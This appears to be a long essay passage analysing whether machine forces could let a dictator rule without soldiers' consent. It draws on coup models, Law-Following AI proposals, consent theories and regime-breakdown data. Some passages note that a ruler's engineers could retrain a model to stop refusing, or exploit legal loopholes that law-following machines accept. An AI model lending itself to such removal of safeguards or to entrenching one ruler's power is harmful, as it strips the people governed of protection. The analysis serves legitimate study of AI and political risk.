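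A cautious ruler could use only simple machines. A drone that just follows a route and matches faces to a list won't plot against anyone. But someone has to plan its routes, write the list and decide what to do when a crowd behaves unexpectedly. If the ruler won't leave this work to advanced AI, he needs people to do it, and he loses much of the independence from people that he bought the machines to get. Machines that can replace more of his staff also give him more reason to worry about what those machines will do.

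### Order in the streets and confusion in the palace

Even a machine that reliably follows instructions needs instructions that match what the ruler wants, and these are hardest to give in a crisis. Lindsay argues that AI has succeeded in business because strong institutions supply plenty of standardised data and broad agreement about what counts as success. Wars are rare, confusing and full of disputes about aims, so he expects AI to do worse in them. He treats AI as a way of making predictions more easily. People still have to judge which outcomes are better, and their judgement becomes more valuable as predictions become easier to make.

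Much of this is reassuring for a ruler who wants to control his own cities. A capital at peace has accurate maps, identity cards and cameras on fixed posts, which makes it much more like a warehouse than like a battlefield. AI systems have also taken on longer and vaguer tasks than those Lindsay considered in 2023. His argument applies better to a coup. The defence minister might announce that the president is ill and has handed over his powers, while someone with the president's voice denies it on the telephone. A machine needs a rule for deciding whose orders to follow, and the people who wrote the rule may never have thought of this case.

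Parnas argued that nobody could test a missile shield under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and machines meant to stop a coup have a similar problem. Riot-control robots are easier to test, because protests happen often and a regime can begin with small ones. But it can't stage a convincing coup as a test, at least not with the real generals, who might use the exercise to seize power.

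### Generals who can see what is coming

A ruler who plans to replace his generals with machines could be in most danger before the first machine arrives, because the generals may not wait to find out whether the machines work. He can hardly order thousands of armed machines without their hearing about it. They will realise that once the machines are ready, he can cut their pay, dismiss them or have them shot. He can promise to look after them, but they know that nothing will force him to keep the promise later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Every delivery makes him harder to overthrow, so officers who would be prepared to act at all have a reason to act early.

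A general who expects to serve for 20 more years might value each year in his post at 1. He thinks a coup today would have a 40% chance of success. If it succeeded he would keep his post, and if it failed he would lose everything. If no robots were coming, loyalty would be worth 20 to him and a coup 8, so he would stay loyal. But if he learns that robots will replace him in four years, loyalty is worth only 4, while the coup is still worth 8. If the chance of success falls by ten percentage points a year as the robots arrive, waiting a year before striking is worth 6.7 and waiting two years is worth 5.6. He therefore does best by striking at once, even though he is no more ambitious than before.

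The ruler could try to buy the general's loyalty. A promised pension wouldn't work because the ruler could cancel it, so the ruler would have to pay in advance. But the general could take the money and still join a coup, keeping it if the coup succeeded. To make loyalty the better choice, the payment would have to exceed about 6.7 years of the general's pay. An oil state may be able to afford that for a few dozen generals, but probably not for a whole officer corps.

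Gradual replacement is less likely to provoke a coup, but only as long as the supporters misjudge how far it will go. If the ruler replaces five of his 50 main supporters and the others believe he will stop there, each has a 90% chance of keeping his post, and loyalty is worth about 18. They have little reason to risk their lives for the five. But if they come to expect another five every year until all 50 have gone, a supporter who doesn't know when his turn will come can expect only about five and a half more years in his post. Most of them would then do better to attempt a coup. To keep them from seeing this coming, the ruler can blame each step on a foreign threat or on corruption, and stop them from sharing what they know. He can also remove the most dangerous generals first by ordinary means, as Xi Jinping has done in his purges.

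Generals could also have reasons to welcome the machines. Armies would probably automate the work of privates long before that of generals, and a commander of robots needn't worry that his troops will refuse to follow him, in war or in a coup. The generals' main concern is therefore who holds the command codes. They may push for automation while they hold the codes, and turn against the ruler when he asks for them. If he lets them keep the codes, he makes the guardianship dilemma worse, because the machines, unlike some soldiers, would not refuse to take part in a coup.

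No ruler has yet tried to replace his army with machines, so the argument rests on reasoning about motives. It also depends on the generals being able to organise. Many dictators have survived for decades even though they had officers who wanted to remove them, because none dared to be the first to suggest it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Generals and party leaders might accept a machine force if they could be sure that it would not arrest them on the ruler's word alone. A design proposed for democracies could in principle offer this assurance. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed mostly by them would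 be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

Older proposals of this kind involved translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them fairly reliably. Future agents could find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in difficult cases. The law would place duties directly on the agents and require developers to design them to fulfil those duties. In a critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies the central legal innovation as giving AI agents duties without the full rights of legal persons.

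O'Keefe and colleagues argue that punishing people afterwards isn't enough, because legal immunities often protect governments and their officials, so the machine itself must refuse to break the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before a government gives power to AI agents, someone must verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. Much of this is still at the research stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming that they agreed.

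The proposal would only weakly constrain a regime that trains its own models. Someone has to require the design, verify it and prevent its later removal, and in a dictatorship the ruler appoints the people who do all three. He also controls the law. Veitch quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that law can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". If a decree permits soldiers to shoot at an unauthorised gathering, a law-following robot may shoot. Xu Qinxian's objections to the martial-law order in 1989 were political and moral, and a machine that checked only whether the order was valid might well have sent in the troops.

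Even a sincere attempt to make the machines obey the law could fail. Davidson and colleagues suggest that people who don't trust AI to interpret the spirit of the law may train it to follow the letter. A leader with very capable AI advisers could then search for a legal loophole that the machines would accept but human officers would never take seriously.

An imported system might be harder to corrupt. If a foreign company ran the AI on its own servers, it could make the AI refuse requests that broke its terms of use, regardless of local law. But no sensible ruler would let a foreign company have the power to switch off the machines that guard him. If he had his own copy of the model instead, his engineers could try to train it to stop refusing.

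Some authoritarian regimes might still want a limited version. A ruling party could design its machines to refuse to arrest members of its top committee unless the committee had voted for the arrest. This would protect the party's leaders from one another without protecting anyone else. It would also calm the generals as long as the ruler could not secretly have the rule changed, which would again depend on who controlled the engineers.

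Machines that refuse unlawful orders could also appeal to the ruler, because they would refuse a general who told them to storm the palace. But the ruler would want them to obey his own orders, lawful or not.

### How much danger a ruler would accept

The ruler has to weigh all these dangers against the danger of keeping a human army. Consider again the ruler with a 5% chance of losing office each year, who can expect about 20 more years. Suppose that machines would cut the yearly chance to 3%, including the risk of hidden flaws and disobedience, but that there is a 20% chance his generals will overthrow him before the machines are ready. If he goes ahead, he has an 80% chance of surviving to expect about 33 years in office, for an average of about 27. On these numbers he should take the risk, even if the chance of an early coup were nearly 40%.

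The answer changes if the ruler is old. A ruler who will die within ten years anyway can expect to spend about eight of them in office with his present army, but only about seven if he tries to automate it. He would face all the danger of automating but die before seeing most of the benefit, though he might go ahead for the sake of an heir. The answer also changes if he is already in serious trouble. With a 20% chance of falling each year, he can expect only five more years in office, and almost any machines would look attractive. So the rulers most willing to take the risk would often have the least time to test the machines.

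A ruler with more time could automate only part of his forces. He might keep a large human army for foreign wars and put a small machine force in the capital, with different people in charge of each. If the machines' engineers betrayed him, he would still have soldiers who outnumbered the machines, and the machines could hold the palace against a few mutinous battalions until loyal troops arrived. Neither force would be safe to rely on alone. The arrangement would still endanger his opponents, because a few thousand machines could be enough to clear the capital's main square after the soldiers had refused.

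## The view that no government can rest on force alone

Even if machines cleared protesters from the main square, a ruler would still need people to collect taxes, run the power stations and tell him what was going wrong, and he would need everybody else to leave the railways and pipelines alone. For more than four centuries, some political thinkers have argued that no ruler can get all of this by force, however well his forces obey. Machines would weaken some versions of this argument far more than others.

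### Borrowed eyes and hands

The French judge Étienne de La Boétie was still a student when he wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated by Harry Kurz, 1942) around 1550. He asked why a million people put up with one tyrant, who is often weak and cowardly. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argued, so he depends on his subjects for the eyes that spy on them, the arms that beat them and the feet that trample their cities. They also grow the crops he plunders and raise the sons he sends to war. La Boétie concluded that they could bring him down without fighting if they stopped serving him.

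This makes freedom sound much easier than it is. A person who stops serving alone goes to prison, so the method works only if a great many people stop at about the same time. La Boétie admitted that people often have to obey force, and said nobody should be amazed when a nation that has lost a war obeys its conquerors, as Athens obeyed the Thirty Tyrants. He also thought that people soon come to obey out of habit, because children who grow up under a tyrant know nothing else and obey him willingly. A ruler with a machine force would resemble a conqueror more than La Boétie's tyrant, since he could watch and coerce his subjects without their help.

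David Hume's essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, first published in 1741, argues that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always outnumber them and so are always stronger. By opinion, Hume meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule and that it protects rightful property. He thought fear also mattered, but was secondary. A tyrant is one man and "his bodily force can reach but a small way", so people fear him only because they expect others to carry out his orders. Hume wrote that even the sultan of Egypt, who might drive his harmless subjects like animals, had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who guarded him, by their opinion.

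Machines would weaken Hume's argument more than La Boétie's. Hume accepted that the sultan could drive the rest of the population against its will as long as the guards were on his side, so in that extreme case only the guards' opinion counted. If the guards were machines, the sultan would have to worry about the opinion of his engineers, but he could otherwise rule a great many people by force.

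However, Hume pointed out in another essay that the sultan could take the life and fortune of any individual but could not impose a new tax. A ruler who can kill any one person may therefore still be unable to make everyone pay. Whether machines would change this depends on why the tax fails. If it fails because the guards side with the taxpayers, replacing the guards with machines would solve the problem. Machines would help much less if people hid their grain or stopped growing it.

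### Arendt's exception

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, is probably the most quoted writer on the limits of force. In *On Violence* (1969), she distinguished power from violence. She used "power" to mean people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence depends on weapons and needs far fewer people, since one machine gunner can hold off hundreds of well-organised opponents.

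Arendt argued that governments had always had such an enormous advantage in weapons that technical improvements hardly mattered, although theorists of revolution had been saying for decades that modern weapons made uprisings hopeless. The advantage lasts only while soldiers obey. Once they stop, the weapons pass to the rebels, which took a few hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. When students and strikers nearly brought down the French government in 1968, even Charles de Gaulle had to travel to see his generals and win their support with concessions. Arendt remarked that he would not have had to leave Paris if he could simply have given commands.

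Arendt then wrote that no government had ever relied only on violence, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. But she added that one development, robot soldiers, could change this. They would remove people from the process altogether and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She took this possibility seriously. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), the magazine version of the argument, repeated a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The date was badly wrong, as armies still consist mostly of people more than half a century later.

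The exception matters because Arendt's reply to the theorists of revolution depends on it. Better tanks made little difference because a crew could refuse to drive them. A tank that needs no crew would make the government's advantage in weapons permanent as long as the machines obeyed. People who cite Arendt to show that a tyranny of machines is impossible leave out the sentence in which she described how one might arise.

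Arendt's exception leaves two of the ruler's problems unsolved. He can destroy whomever he pleases only if he knows whom to destroy, and in her account informers supplied that knowledge. He would need machines to replace informers as well as soldiers. Cameras and software that reads messages can already do some of the informers' work, though a neighbour may notice things that a camera misses.

The other problem is that his button can only destroy. Arendt held that violence can break up any group but can't make people act together on the ruler's behalf. Her example was the Soviet Union after Stalin, where she thought officials gave up mass terror because they saw that it would paralyse the country, not because they feared a revolt. She considered terror the best protection against revolt. She also thought that Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre and submission if he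 had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. So she believed that a ruthless enough ruler could prevent an uprising even with human soldiers. But he could not make a terrorised country work properly, and that would matter to him only as long as he needed its work.

### Consent from soldiers, workers and bystanders

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a practical theory of resistance, which activists have used in many countries. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help him, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. Sharp thought all six depend on cooperation. A machine force would directly supply only the ability to punish, and would replace some of the people and skills that punishment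 used to require.

Sharp argued that punishment alone works only if people fear it and go back to obeying. But soldiers in war often keep advancing under fire, and strikers may stay out after the police have shot some of them. Violence against peaceful people can also turn the ruler's troops, officials and foreign governments against him, an effect Sharp called "political jiu-jitsu". If machines replaced the troops, the officials and foreign governments could still turn against him.

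Sharp observed that resisters most often win when the ruler gives them part of what they want because he calculates that he can't do better. Machines could change that calculation even though it doesn't require a mutiny, because the possibility of one is among the things he weighs. If he were certain that his forces would obey, he might offer nothing.

In Sharp's theory, refusing to cooperate hurts a ruler in proportion to how much he depends on the people who refuse, a condition his admirers tend to overlook. The theory therefore allows for a government that needs hardly anyone, though it implies that none has existed yet.

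*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls Sharp's position a "consent theory" and counts both active support and passive acquiescence as consent. This very broad definition covers the soldier who fires when ordered, the miner who works for wages and the villager who does not sabotage the railway. A ruler needs all three, but for different reasons, and machines would reduce his need for some more than for others.

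Armed machines largely remove a ruler's need for soldiers' consent, but he still needs other workers, such as miners. Guards can force miners to work and beat those who bring up too little ore, because ore is easy to weigh. Forcing people to do skilled work is harder, because they can do it badly in ways that only another expert would notice. Sharp listed deliberate incompetence among the weapons of officials and technicians. Skilled work can still be forced in some cases. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues designed a successful bomber while they were prisoners, perhaps because anyone can see whether an aeroplane flies. A ruler could stop depending on workers altogether only if machines did their work, and machines that can patrol a mine may not be able to dig or repair it.

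The villager has a different kind of leverage, because sabotage takes far fewer people than a strike. In a country of 10 million people, the ruler would barely notice if 1% of them stopped working. If the same 100,000 people each cut one cable a year, he would have to repair about 270 cables a day. Even a ruler who had replaced all his soldiers and workers would still need nearly everyone who could reach his equipment to leave it alone, though they could do so out of fear or indifference without thinking him legitimate.

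### Whether robots could hold a mine or a city

A 2026 debate on the internet forum LessWrong was mostly about this last kind of consent. It began in April with the essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, which links the success of modern democracies partly to weapons that favoured large numbers of willing soldiers, and suggests that this period may be ending. If cheap, smart weapons and good information now win wars, a state could be strong without being popular. Its robots would follow orders that people would refuse, and it could find and kill dissenters cheaply. Rulers have sometimes recruited police from a different ethnic group so that the police would feel less sympathy for the crowd, and autonomous weapons would offer the same advantage on a much larger scale. Mass protest would become easy to ignore, although the essay allows that a few hackers or saboteurs might still disrupt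 large systems.

The most persistent critic in the discussion replied that winning the battle is easier than occupying the country afterwards. In the critic's view, the difficulty of occupation protects countries from conquest, because guerrillas can make an occupation not worth continuing. Drones don't help much with this, since the occupier has to convince the population that the government is legitimate. The critic thought that the only occupations to succeed so far had used very large numbers of riflemen and police. A government that its people no longer accept faces the same problem at home, where protests can force it, in effect, to fight to occupy its own cities. The critic estimated, without giving a source, that governments lose such fights between 5% and 20% of the time. If that is right, a government that went through ten of them would have between an 11% and a 60% chance of surviving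 them all.

One defender of the essay answered that this assumes the ruler wants something from the population. If robots make both the goods and more robots, the ruler needs only the mines and other resources, and can let people think what they like. The critic replied that no number of robots could protect the mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or remove the people living there.

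The claim about numbers looks too strong. Suppose a ruler depends on income from oil that reaches the coast through a 500-kilometre pipeline. If he posts one robot every 100 metres, he needs 5,000 of them. They would cost him at most $45 million a year at the hoped-for price of less than $9,000 a year for a robot that runs nonstop. A pipeline that carries 500,000 barrels a day, at $60 a barrel, earns that much in a day and a half. Even if sufficiently tough robots cost ten times as much, he could pay for them with about two weeks' income. He could probably afford human guards too, but he would need several for each post to cover every shift, and some might take bribes or side with the saboteurs.

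The robots would still have to detect the attack in time. A buried charge may look like the soil around it, and a small drone can fly over the guards. Another commenter pointed out that Iran had overwhelmed its neighbours' air defences with cheap drones, although Iran is a state with factories, which villagers would not have. The guards also protect only what is near them, and the pumps may depend on a power line 50 kilometres away.

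A city is much harder to guard than a pipeline because saboteurs live and work among their targets. The regime has to catch them, and the result depends on how many others take their place. Suppose 1,000 people take up sabotage and the machines catch each one after two attacks on average. If nobody replaces them, the regime suffers 2,000 attacks and then the attacks stop. If every two arrests provoke one more person to join, the total is 4,000. If every arrest provokes at least one, the attacks continue indefinitely. Better machines would reduce the number of attacks per saboteur, but the number of replacements depends mainly on how people feel about the regime and how frightened they are.

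The critic's argument is stronger here, but a regime has options besides legitimacy and massacre. If it punishes whole districts for one explosion, people have little reason to stay out of the fight, because keeping quiet won't protect them. If it reliably punishes only the person who planted the bomb, others can stay safe by doing nothing, and most of them probably will. Good surveillance would make it easier to punish only the bomber, so a regime with accurate machines might hold a city that hated it while killing fairly few people. The essay's point about finding dissenters cheaply leads toward this conclusion. The critic answered that a ruler doesn't gain from killing his opponents just because he knows who they are, but the ruler might gain if punishing a few of them kept everyone else quiet.

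Other commenters thought the critic relied too heavily on the examples of Iraq and Afghanistan. One argued that attackers no longer need to occupy a country, because wrecking its air defences and factories is enough. That may be true of wars between states, but a ruler who wrecked his own capital could not go on living off it. Another commenter noted that the survival of the United States was never at stake in either occupation. American troops could go home when the losses became too great, whereas a dictator who loses control of his own country may have nowhere to go. He would accept far greater losses, and far more casualties among his subjects, before he gave up.

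### How far the ruler would go

One participant observed that the two sides had much the same model and differed only over how willing the ruler would be to kill or displace the population. The critic had repeatedly said that robots would fail unless the ruler was willing to do this, and the participant wrote that this willingness "looks like a crux parameter". An unwilling ruler needs at least the passive acceptance of people who could damage what he lives on, but the critic's argument doesn't protect those people from a ruler who is willing.

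Displacing people is much more common than killing them. China moved more than a million people to build the Three Gorges Dam, and a government that can do that for a dam could clear the villages around a mine. Emptying a large city would be harder, but some rulers have gone a long way towards it. The Syrian civil war drove more than half of the population from their homes, in large part because the government bombed and besieged its own towns. Bashar al-Assad was ruthless enough to do this, but his regime still fell in December 2024, when his soldiers were no longer willing to defend him and stopped fighting. A reliable machine force would have kept defending him.

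Rulers have been held back partly by their dependence on other people, although the participants mostly treated willingness as a matter of the ruler's character. A ruler who orders a massacre risks a mutiny and loses the taxes and labour of the people he kills. Armed machines would reduce the risk of mutiny, and machines that could do the victims' work would reduce the economic loss. The same ruler might then be willing to do things he would not have considered before. He might still fear foreign retaliation or the anger of officials with relatives in the city, or want a nation to rule and not just its mines.

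## How often regimes have fallen because soldiers would not obey

The more often mutinies bring rulers down, the more a ruler would gain by removing the risk of one. Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people inside their own government. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by unconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

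Machines that never refused to fire on a crowd could have helped at most the 62 leaders who fell to uprisings or public pressure, about a fifth of the total, so a sceptic could conclude that machines would change little. But Svolik defines a coup broadly, as the forced removal of a leader by any insider. His examples include Ghanaian officers ousting Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 and party colleagues replacing Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964. When officers stage a coup, most of the soldiers involved are obeying a commander who has turned against the ruler, and the ruler would be safer if they refused.

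The soldiers' refusal matters more in the smaller group of uprisings. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered his forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was a prisoner. Svolik rightly describes this as a successful popular uprising, but the protesters would have found it much harder to overthrow Ceaușescu if the army had kept shooting.

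Uprisings have also brought down a larger share of autocrats since the period that makes up most of Svolik's count. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended his data to 2012. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office fell to military coups, but in the last decade of the data fewer than 10% did. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, though that period is short and includes the Arab Spring. These shares are lower than Svolik's partly because they include autocrats who left through elections, term limits or death. Coups have since returned in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon.

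*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) found that coups and uprisings both come in waves. Coups were relatively common in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and had almost returned to those levels by the 2010s. This suggests that neither danger goes away for good, so a ruler who wanted his regime to last for generations would have to prepare for both.

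### When the regime falls with its leader

A count of fallen leaders exaggerates how often regimes fall, because a regime can outlive its leader. Geddes and colleagues found that about 5% of monarchs lost office each year, but only about 2% of monarchies ended. In military regimes, 16% to 20% of leaders and about 13% of regimes fell each year. The two rates were similar in personalist dictatorships, because little remains of such a regime without the man who built it. A force of autonomous machines that saved a personalist dictator would therefore usually save his regime too. In a party regime, it might only protect the leader from his own party, which would have survived without him.

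Personal dictators also have the strongest reasons to want such protection. Geddes and colleagues found that coercion, which they define as a coup, uprising, insurgency or foreign invasion, ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that broke down and more than 60% of the dominant-party ones. Military regimes more often left power through elections or rule changes they made themselves. After losing office, 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

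However, protecting the leader can harm the regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in one man makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-led ones. A machine force that obeyed only the leader would concentrate power to an extreme degree. The pattern might not hold for machines, because earlier dictators concentrated power by means such as purges and promoting cronies, which weaken a party in ways that machines need not. Still, the finding gives a party's leaders some reason to worry about the regime as well as their own safety.

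Many regimes also end without a fight. Djuve and colleagues recorded how more than 1,900 regimes ended in 197 states and territories between 1789 and 2016. Coups of all kinds were the most common ending, but people in power also very often changed the regime themselves, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic. No army can stop a government from changing its own rules, although a government may do so because it doubts its army.

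These proportions depend on what counts as a new regime. For the country-years in both datasets, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy. Geddes and colleagues treat the Shahs' rule in Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, but Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953.

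Djuve and colleagues also found that poor countries were much more likely to lose a regime to a popular uprising. The countries that could most easily afford advanced machine forces therefore tend to face less danger from uprisings. This weakens the case that machines would change much, at least until poor dictatorships can afford to import them.

### Protest campaigns and defections

These datasets classify how a regime ended, which doesn't always show whether soldiers refused to defend it. If a revolt weakens a government and a coup then removes it, Djuve and colleagues have to decide which mattered more, though they record both in a second variable. Research on protest campaigns examines defection more directly.

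The best-known work is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan also recorded whether large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders. This happened in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and nonviolent campaigns were far more likely to succeed when it did.

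Roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection. They might have won through strikes, foreign pressure or a split among the leaders, and obedient machines would not directly have prevented any of these. But some of the governments they faced must have given way because they expected their soldiers to refuse orders, and nobody knows how many did.

The other half is also hard to interpret. Soldiers often desert because they can see the government is losing, so some of the defections may have resulted from the campaign's success and done little to cause it. In such cases, machines that kept operating would delay the fall of a regime that had already lost its officials and its money, though a delay may be enough to save the ruler if the protesters tire first.

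Critics have also questioned the list of campaigns. It leaves out movements that the police crushed before they reached 1,000 participants, so it probably overstates how often protest succeeds. People may also choose nonviolence where it already has a good chance of working. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots and attacks on police. This matters for machines because a riot can beat the police by exhausting them, without persuading any of them to change sides, and robots can also run out of battery power and ammunition.

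Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about a third of nonviolent campaigns in the previous decade had succeeded, down from around 65% in the 1990s. Governments achieved this decline with human forces. If they keep getting better at defeating protests, mutiny will become a smaller problem for them, and replacing soldiers with machines will prevent fewer defeats.

### Why a general stays loyal

An army's loyalty depends partly on what its commanders expect to gain from a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then either stages a coup or stays loyal. A threat then arrives, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home, and whoever is in charge has to defeat it. If the threat wins, the general gets nothing, whether he was loyal or not. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength divided by the combined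 strength of both sides.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general values ruling the country at 1 and his present position at 0.5, and that he loses 0.1 by attempting a coup. His army has a strength of 4 and the palace guard a strength of 1, so a coup has an 80% chance of success. If the outside threat also has a strength of 1, the army has an 80% chance of defeating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.54, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 12, the army has only a 25% chance of defeating it. Loyalty is then worth about 0.13 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal, because the graver threat reduces what he can expect to gain from a coup while the 0.1 he loses by attempting one stays the same.

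The general rebels only if p × (q − b) is greater than c, where p is his chance of defeating the outside threat, q is the chance that a coup succeeds, b is the value of his present position and c is the loss he takes by attempting a coup. A ruler can make a coup less attractive by paying the general more, increasing the loss from a coup, or giving him a weaker army. If both men know how large the threat is, the ruler can always find a combination that prevents a coup, but it sometimes leaves the army too weak to defeat the enemy.

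Keeping the army weak enough to avoid a coup can greatly reduce the ruler's chance of defeating a threat. Suppose the threat has a strength of 4. If coups were impossible, the ruler would build an army with a strength of 16, which would win 80% of the time. With the general in the example, any army stronger than about 2.85 would provoke a coup, so the ruler has to stop there, and his chance of defeating the threat falls to about 42%.

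McMahon and Slantchev assume that the ruler has already taken the other usual coup-proofing measures, such as dispersing units, staffing them with men from other regions and making commanders communicate through central channels. Some of these measures also weaken the army, because they make it harder for officers to coordinate in battle. But McMahon and Slantchev reject the common idea that dictators should prefer incompetent generals. In their model, a ruler has to pay for weapons but not for talent, so if he wants a weaker army, he does better to keep a capable general and buy him less equipment.

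A machine with no interests of its own would gain nothing from a coup, however strong it was, so the ruler in the example could build the full army of 16 and almost double his chance of defeating the threat. Counts of fallen dictators don't capture this benefit, because a ruler who never faces a coup may have avoided one by keeping his army weak. Machines could let him build a stronger army without raising the risk of a coup.

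But the benefit disappears if a general commands the machines, because he would still value ruling the country more than his present position. McMahon and Slantchev note that plotters have to win over or neutralise the units outside the plot. They suggest this difficulty might help explain why the huge armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China have stayed out of politics. A general whose machines obeyed him would have fewer people to persuade, so a large army would no longer protect the ruler in this way.

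In the model, coups happen when the general knows more about the outside threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a serious threat builds a strong army, and if the general can see that the threat is small, he has both the means and the motive to take over. Machines that passed their sensor data to the ruler would reduce this gap in knowledge. If they also could not rebel, a ruler who overestimated a threat would only waste money. The machines would add less protection against coups for a ruler facing a grave threat that everyone can see, since his generals already have good reason to stay loyal.

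### Why an army stands aside

When a crowd overthrows a president, the next government usually still needs an army, and the same officers may run it. McMahon and Slantchev leave this out by assuming that an army gets nothing if the outside threat wins. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) includes it, in a model where the army can stand aside as well as stage a coup. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to risk much for the ruler. In his model, a competent army stays loyal only if the opposition is radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime's elite.

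The army fights when it expects more from fighting than from life under the new government. In another invented example, a professional army values life under the present ruler at 10 and under the protesters' government at 8. It has a 90% chance of crushing the protests, would get nothing if it tried and failed, and would lose 2 in casualties and disgrace either way. Fighting is therefore worth 7, and the army stands aside. A less capable guard from the ruler's own clan has only a 70% chance of success but expects just 1 under a new government. If its other values are the same as the army's, fighting is worth 5 to the guard, so it fights and protects the ruler better than the more capable army does.

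The answer changes if the protesters are revolutionaries who would shoot the officers. The professional army then also expects only 1 under the new government, so it fights, and it is more likely to win than the guard. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* finds the same pattern in a model where the dictator chooses between a professional army and a personal one. Against a moderate opposition, the dictator does best with the personal army and loses no effectiveness by choosing it. A strong revolutionary threat pushes him towards the professional army, which makes a coup more likely.

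Syria fits this fairly well. In 2014, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz contrasted the professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia with Syria's largely clan-based security services, which had rushed to defend the regime. But those forces gave up ten years later. The guard in the example would also stop fighting once its chance of success fell below 30%, because fighting would then be worth less than 1. So a ruler can't count on even a personal guard once the guard thinks he is losing.

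A machine has nothing to gain from the next government, so it would have no reason to stand aside and would keep fighting even with a 10% chance of success. It could be as skilled as a professional army and more committed than a clan guard. Machines would change more in Paine's model than in McMahon and Slantchev's, because they would remove the risk that the army stands aside. A ruler can't prevent that just by keeping his army weak, since a weak army can stand aside as easily as a strong one.

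The engineers who maintain the machines could expect to keep their jobs under a new government, much like professional officers, because it would want people who could run the country's robots. By Paine's reasoning, a ruler should therefore want engineers who would suffer if he fell. He could choose relatives, or involve his engineers so deeply in the repression that the next government would put them on trial.

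### Beijing, Leipzig, Cairo and Tehran

In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian's refusal to obey did little to change the outcome. China's leaders could draw on armies from several regions, and Xu's own 38th Group Army joined the assault under other commanders. When troops first tried to enter the city, on 20 May, crowds surrounded their trucks, and the army pulled back for almost two weeks. During the delay, soldiers listened to students and accepted food from residents. Machines could not have been persuaded and might have saved the leaders time, though a crowd could still have blocked the road.

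In East Germany in the autumn of 1989, soldiers never had to decide whether to shoot. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the government had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militia. Some members of the factory militias had already refused to turn out. Local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, the officials in charge let the march go ahead, and nobody gave the order to fire. Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him as leader nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

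Reliable machines would have removed the officials' doubts about whether their forces would obey, but not their reluctance to cause a massacre in the middle of a German city. Nor would machines have won back the support of Moscow, which kept its own troops in their barracks. Some of the restraint came from people who had the authority to order the shooting, and a machine force would remove that restraint only if it also took the decision away from them.

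In Egypt in 2011, the army's leaders themselves stood aside. Protests began on 25 January, and crowds overwhelmed the police three days later. The army moved into Cairo but announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the protesters. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took over. The army kept its power through the change, as one would expect from Paine's argument, and in 2013 it removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi.

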